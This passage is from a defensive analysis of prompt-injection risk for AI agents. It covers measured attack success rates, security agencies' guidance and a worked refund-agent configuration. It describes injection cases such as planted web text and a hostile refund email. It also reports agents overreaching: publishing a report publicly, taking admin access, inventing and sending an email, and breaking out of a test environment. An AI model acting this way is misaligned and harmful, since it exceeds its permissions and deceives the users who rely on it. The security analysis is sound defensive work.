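Changes in the attacker also distort comparisons over time. Attacks in coding succeeded in 0% of attempts against Opus 4.6 in February and 0.56% against Opus 5 in July. The increase does not necessarily mean that Opus 5 is weaker, because Shade had practised for the July test on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models.

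Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Luna (2.94%) and Terra (3.32%) than against Sol (3.77%). The order is reversed in results Anthropic gives from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol.

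### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Opus 5 system card makes it possible to compare this formula with measured results, for models without added safeguards:

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
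|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |

OpenAI's model ran through its public service, which may include safeguards, so the comparison between companies is not exact.

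Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than the formula predicts, because the successes are concentrated in a few weak spots. In the graphical test, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts (7.5%) worked. A deployer whose system resembles that scenario faces much more risk than the overall average of 0.54% suggests, and usually has no way of knowing it.

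In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but persistent attackers broke 13 of 40 scenarios, so the two measures could lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is safe. The detector reduced these figures to 0.18% and 4 of 40. The success rate per attempt suits a deployer who expects occasional generic attacks, while the number of scenarios broken suits one whose system is worth attacking repeatedly. Anthropic points out that its test attackers had an advantage, since real ones usually don't know the exact set-up and may be noticed if they keep trying.

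Attackers can also make many attempts at once. Anthropic notes that a single text planted on a public web page can target every agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page, an attack that works on only 0.2% of them still gets about 200 to follow the attacker's instructions.

### Whether better models make settings matter less

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection since early 2025. For Operator, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without protections, the model was vulnerable in 62% of them. Instructions in the prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model was vulnerable in 23%. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic's results on fixed sets of scenarios also improve from one model to the next, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos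 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again.

Like tool limits, automated approval prevents fewer attacks on a more resistant model doing the same job. In the Trajectory Labs test, it prevented about 13 successful attacks per 100 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than one per 1,000 on the Claude models. The classifier also blocks some harmless actions, and that drawback does not shrink in the same way.

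However, a model that resists attacks in one job may not resist them in another. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in Anthropic's coding test, where 0.45% of attempts against it succeeded, but 29.7% succeeded in the browser test. Settings that limit what the agent can do are most useful when nobody has tested the model in the job it will do.

People also give better models more to do. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours, and they may read far more outside text in that time. In the unprotected browser test, attacks succeeded about 8.5 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. If a user therefore let Opus 5 read nine times as many hostile pages, the expected number of successful attacks would be slightly higher than before.

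An agent that resists injection can still overreach on its own. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. A user asked another agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Neither case involved an attacker, and auto mode stopped both actions.

Limits can matter more for a newer model than for the one it replaces. Opus 4.6 resisted injection better than its predecessor in most tests. But when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks in a graphical environment, it found unwanted workarounds more often than earlier models, sometimes despite instructions in the prompt not to. For example, when a user asked it to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes invented the email and sent it. An agent that could only write drafts would have left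 the invented email for the user to check.

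## What security agencies and professional bodies recommend

Few deployers can run attack tests on the scale of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so many depend on guidance from government security agencies and professional bodies. This guidance is expert judgement based on long-established security principles and on how known attacks worked. The three guides compared below give no figures for how much any setting reduces successful attacks.

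### The joint guide from five countries

The most detailed official document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with five other agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. One of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced it on 1 May.

The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In their invented example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs show a trusted agent doing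 its usual work.

To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with the least access its task needs. They also recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete and that high-impact actions require a new credential. Expiry does little against an injected instruction that takes effect during the job, but it helps against stolen credentials. In the Cline case, the attacker used the npm token 20 days after stealing it.

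On design and configuration, the agencies warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, because a program may keep applying an old "allow" decision after circumstances have changed. They recommend checking permissions on every request. They also warn about unvetted outside components, incomplete lists of permitted tools, and agents that share an environment, where an attacker who controls one can reach the others.

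The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. In OpenAI's agents, the model decides when to ask. The agencies want a person to approve an action before it runs if an error would do serious harm. Their examples include system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by several agents and a person when the stakes are high. They offer no evidence that several agents are safer than one. If all the agents run on the same model and read the same hostile email, the same text may fool them all.

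The agencies' broadest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't define low risk, but ask organisations to classify actions by their possible impact, how likely that impact is and whether someone can reverse it. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

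The guide's scenarios are illustrative, but the ASD has since linked its advice to two real events. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an OpenAI test in which models broke out of their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Both events support limiting what an agent can reach, but neither involved prompt injection, so they do not show how well the recommended settings stop an attacker.

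### The NCSC's advice on prompt injection

The UK's NCSC co-wrote the joint guide, but its December 2025 post deals more directly with prompt injection. Developers can't remove the weakness, so David C, who wrote the post, advises them to concentrate on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He adopts a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no tools that the company wouldn't give the stranger.

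The rule is hard to apply. An assistant that reads a stranger's email and then checks its owner's calendar breaks it, because the assistant has more access than the stranger. The deployer can split the job, as in the dual-model design, or allow some access and accept the risk. David C adds that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

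He also recommends logging tool calls that fail. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right, and the failed calls may reveal it. Alhindi's experiment suggests that a hijacked agent would produce many of them. But agents that haven't been hijacked also try to use tools they don't have, so someone has to work out how many failed calls are normal.

The post expresses doubt about filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword a message endlessly, and about any claim that a product can "stop" prompt injection. The joint guide recommends injection filters, but only as a partial measure. The two positions are compatible if a deployer uses a filter to reduce the number of attacks and doesn't give the agent extra access because the filter is in place.

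### OWASP's lists

OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first again, while excessive agency rose from sixth to third. For prompt injection, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. For excessive agency, it still recommends fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions.

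OWASP's top ranking for prompt injection rests on judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not have made the list if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP explains that security teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. Classification may lower the count further, because a database could classify an injected agent's leak of customer files as sensitive information disclosure.

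The evidence from incidents is stronger for excessive agency. In the project's announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, who traced the Cline attack, as saying that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Bargury's company, Zenity, backs the project, and other backers sell security products for agents, so they benefit when the danger looks large. The incident data also only help to rank the risks and do not show how many incidents a given protection would have prevented.

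For more detail on prompt injection, deployers can turn to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for language models. According to SC Media, it advises giving the model narrowly scoped access tokens, handling function calls in ordinary application code and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which one of its leaders described in an OWASP press release as "grounded in real-world attacks and mitigations". The joint guide lists the agentic Top 10 as further reading and cautions that the 2025 list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents.

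### What NIST has published so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing "overlays" that adapt its large catalogue of security controls to particular AI systems. The planned overlays listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* include one for single agents and another for teams of agents. In October 2026, the only draft overlay available was an outline for predictive AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order directing US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

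Other NIST documents lay the groundwork for later guidance. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Commenters also asked the government for guidance on implementation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) provides a draft vocabulary of attacks and mitigations to inform later standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series of posts on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do.

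NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. It defines these incidents as actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, which excludes prompt injection.

### How the guides compare

The table compares the joint guide, the NCSC post and OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency, none of which makes any measure compulsory. It leaves out NIST because NIST has not finished its guidance for agents.

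| Measure | Joint guide | NCSC post | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool limits | Advised: an approved list of tools and versions | Advised: no privileged tools while reading strangers' text | Advised: few tools, each with few functions |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | Advised: one identity per agent, with credentials that expire | Absent | Partly: narrow access in the user's name, but nothing on expiry |
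| Network restrictions | Advised: isolation, and approval for outgoing traffic | Absent | Partly: leave out tools that fetch web pages |
| Output validation | Advised: check critical facts against several sources | Absent | Partly: check each request to another system (a separate entry covers output) |
| Confirmation | Advised for high-impact actions | Absent | Advised for high-impact actions |
| Monitoring | Advised for all agent operations | Advised, including failed calls | Advised, to limit damage |
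| Measurements of how well it works | None | None, but links to research | None |

The joint guide comes closest to setting a requirement in its conclusion, where the agencies call monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". The NCSC post is short and covers one weakness, so the absence of a measure does not mean that David C opposes it.

The guides differ on how a deployer should set up credentials. The joint guide recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that logs show which agent acted. OWASP recommends that actions taken for a user run with that user's permissions, so that an agent serving one person can't open another's files. A deployer can do both by giving the agent its own identity and granting it one user's access for the duration of one task.

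### A customer-support agent that can issue refunds

Suppose a shop wants an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. The agent would have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, because it would read untrusted text, see private records and move money.

The joint guide contains a similar invented case. A support agent sorts customer requests and retrieves account details. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, uses the system's stored permission decisions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request and keeping the refund system separate would both have made the attack harder.

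It isn't clear that the agencies would accept a refund agent at all, and the guide leaves the shop to decide whether the task is low-risk and non-sensitive. Refunds involve money and customer records, so a strict reader could conclude that the task is neither, in which case the agent may prepare a refund but a person must issue it. A more permissive reader could argue that a $20 refund to the card that paid for the order is low-risk, since the loss is small and the money can't go to a stranger.

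Applied to a shop's refunds, David C's rule means that an agent reading a customer's email should be able to request a refund but not issue one, since the customer can't issue one either. A separate refund service, built as ordinary software, then applies fixed rules and either pays the refund or passes the request to a person. Because anyone can forge a sender's address, the shop should treat the writer as a stranger until they log in.

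Here is one way to apply the guides' general advice to each setting. Some details, such as paying only to the original card, are not in the guides.

| Setting | Configuration | What the guides leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up an order, draft a reply and request a refund | Whether the agent may send routine replies itself |
| Credentials | Its own identity, with access to one verified customer's orders until the case closes | How strong the customer's proof of identity must be |
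| Data sources | The customer's messages, marked as untrusted, and that customer's order records | Whether to open attachments |
| Network access | The mail, order and refund systems only | Which outside services, if any, to add |
| Output handling | The refund service accepts an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list, checks them against its records and pays only to the original card | Which other facts to check |
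| Approval rules | A person approves any refund above a set amount | The amount |
| Logging | Record messages, tool calls and refusals where the agent can't change them | How many refusals should raise an alarm |

Suppose an attacker sends an email containing instructions for the agent to refund someone else's $900 order to a new card. Even if the model follows them, the agent can't open the other customer's order, and the refund request has no field for a new card. The system also logs the refused attempt to open the order. The attacker can still buy something, claim it never arrived and ask for a refund, but a dishonest customer could try this with a human employee too.

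The shop has to set the approval limit itself, because both guides that recommend confirmation reserve it for "high-impact" actions without attaching a sum of money to the term. One way to choose is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it should prevent. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *p* the share of refund requests that are fraudulent, and *r* the chance that the reviewer refuses a fraudulent one. A review is worth its cost if the refund is larger than

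x = c ÷ (p × r)

If a review takes three minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, *c* is $1.50. Suppose 2% of requests are fraudulent.

| Chance that the reviewer refuses a fraudulent refund | Refund above which a review pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 75.8%, as in the best result from Hossain and colleagues | $99 |
| 50% | $150 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | $551 |

The two studies tested other kinds of request, so their rates only indicate a range. Under the formula, a shop with less attentive reviewers should ask them to review fewer refunds, because reviews that rarely catch fraud are not worth their cost on small sums. The formula treats attention as fixed, although sending reviewers more requests may make them less careful. It also leaves out the cost of refusing honest customers.

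Attackers who learn the limit will stay just below it. If the limit is $150 and 10% of the requests just under it become fraudulent, reviewing requests above $30 would pay for itself at the 50% refusal rate. Lowering the limit would help, but reviewers would see many more requests. OWASP recommends rate limits. If the refund service pays no more than $2,000 a day without approval, an attacker asking for $149 each time gets at most 13 payments before every further request goes to a person. The cap works even if every reviewer is careless, as long as the software enforces it. However, an attacker can use up the day's allowance and make honest customers wait.

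### The objection that strict limits backfire

An agent with this configuration can't refund a customer who has closed the original card, or sort out an order placed under a different email address. Strict limits make agents less useful, and they may also lead people to bypass them. Zhong and colleagues found that users turned off sandboxes that kept blocking legitimate work. A support team under pressure might give the agent a broader login, leaving the shop worse off than it would be with a moderate limit that everyone accepted.

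In the joint guide, the agencies recommend that organisations put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, even if this makes systems less useful. Their procurement scenario, in which the trouble starts with an attempt to reduce friction, illustrates why. Putting safety first is a value judgement, and it is easier to accept for a defence ministry than for a shop where a mistake costs $20.

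David C uses the history of SQL injection to argue for building the limits in early. Few of the websites that came to depend on SQL databases were protected against it, and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks before safer defaults became common. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course. The comparison supports safe defaults, but people have more reason to resist limits on agents because these often take away something useful, while parameterised queries remove SQL injection without taking away anything a website needs.

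OWASP advises putting the permission check in the system that carries out the action, which works better when people switch protections off. A support worker who turns off every confirmation prompt in the agent program still can't raise the refund service's cap. Managers can, so the shop needs to control who may change the cap and record each change.

The agencies also recommend starting with little access, expanding it as the organisation gains confidence, and withdrawing it after failures. The shop might begin with drafts only, then allow automatic refunds up to $20, and later up to $100. None of the three guides explains how to keep approvers attentive as the number of requests grows, although people often approve bad requests.

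The agencies also don't specify how much evidence should justify each increase in the limit. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 refunds and a later audit finds no bad ones. If the refunds were independent, the true rate of bad refunds could still be as high as 0.3%. The record also shows very little about prompt injection if nobody tried to attack the agent during that time. The agencies do recommend regular attack tests, which for this shop would mean sending the agent hostile emails in a test copy of the system before each increase.
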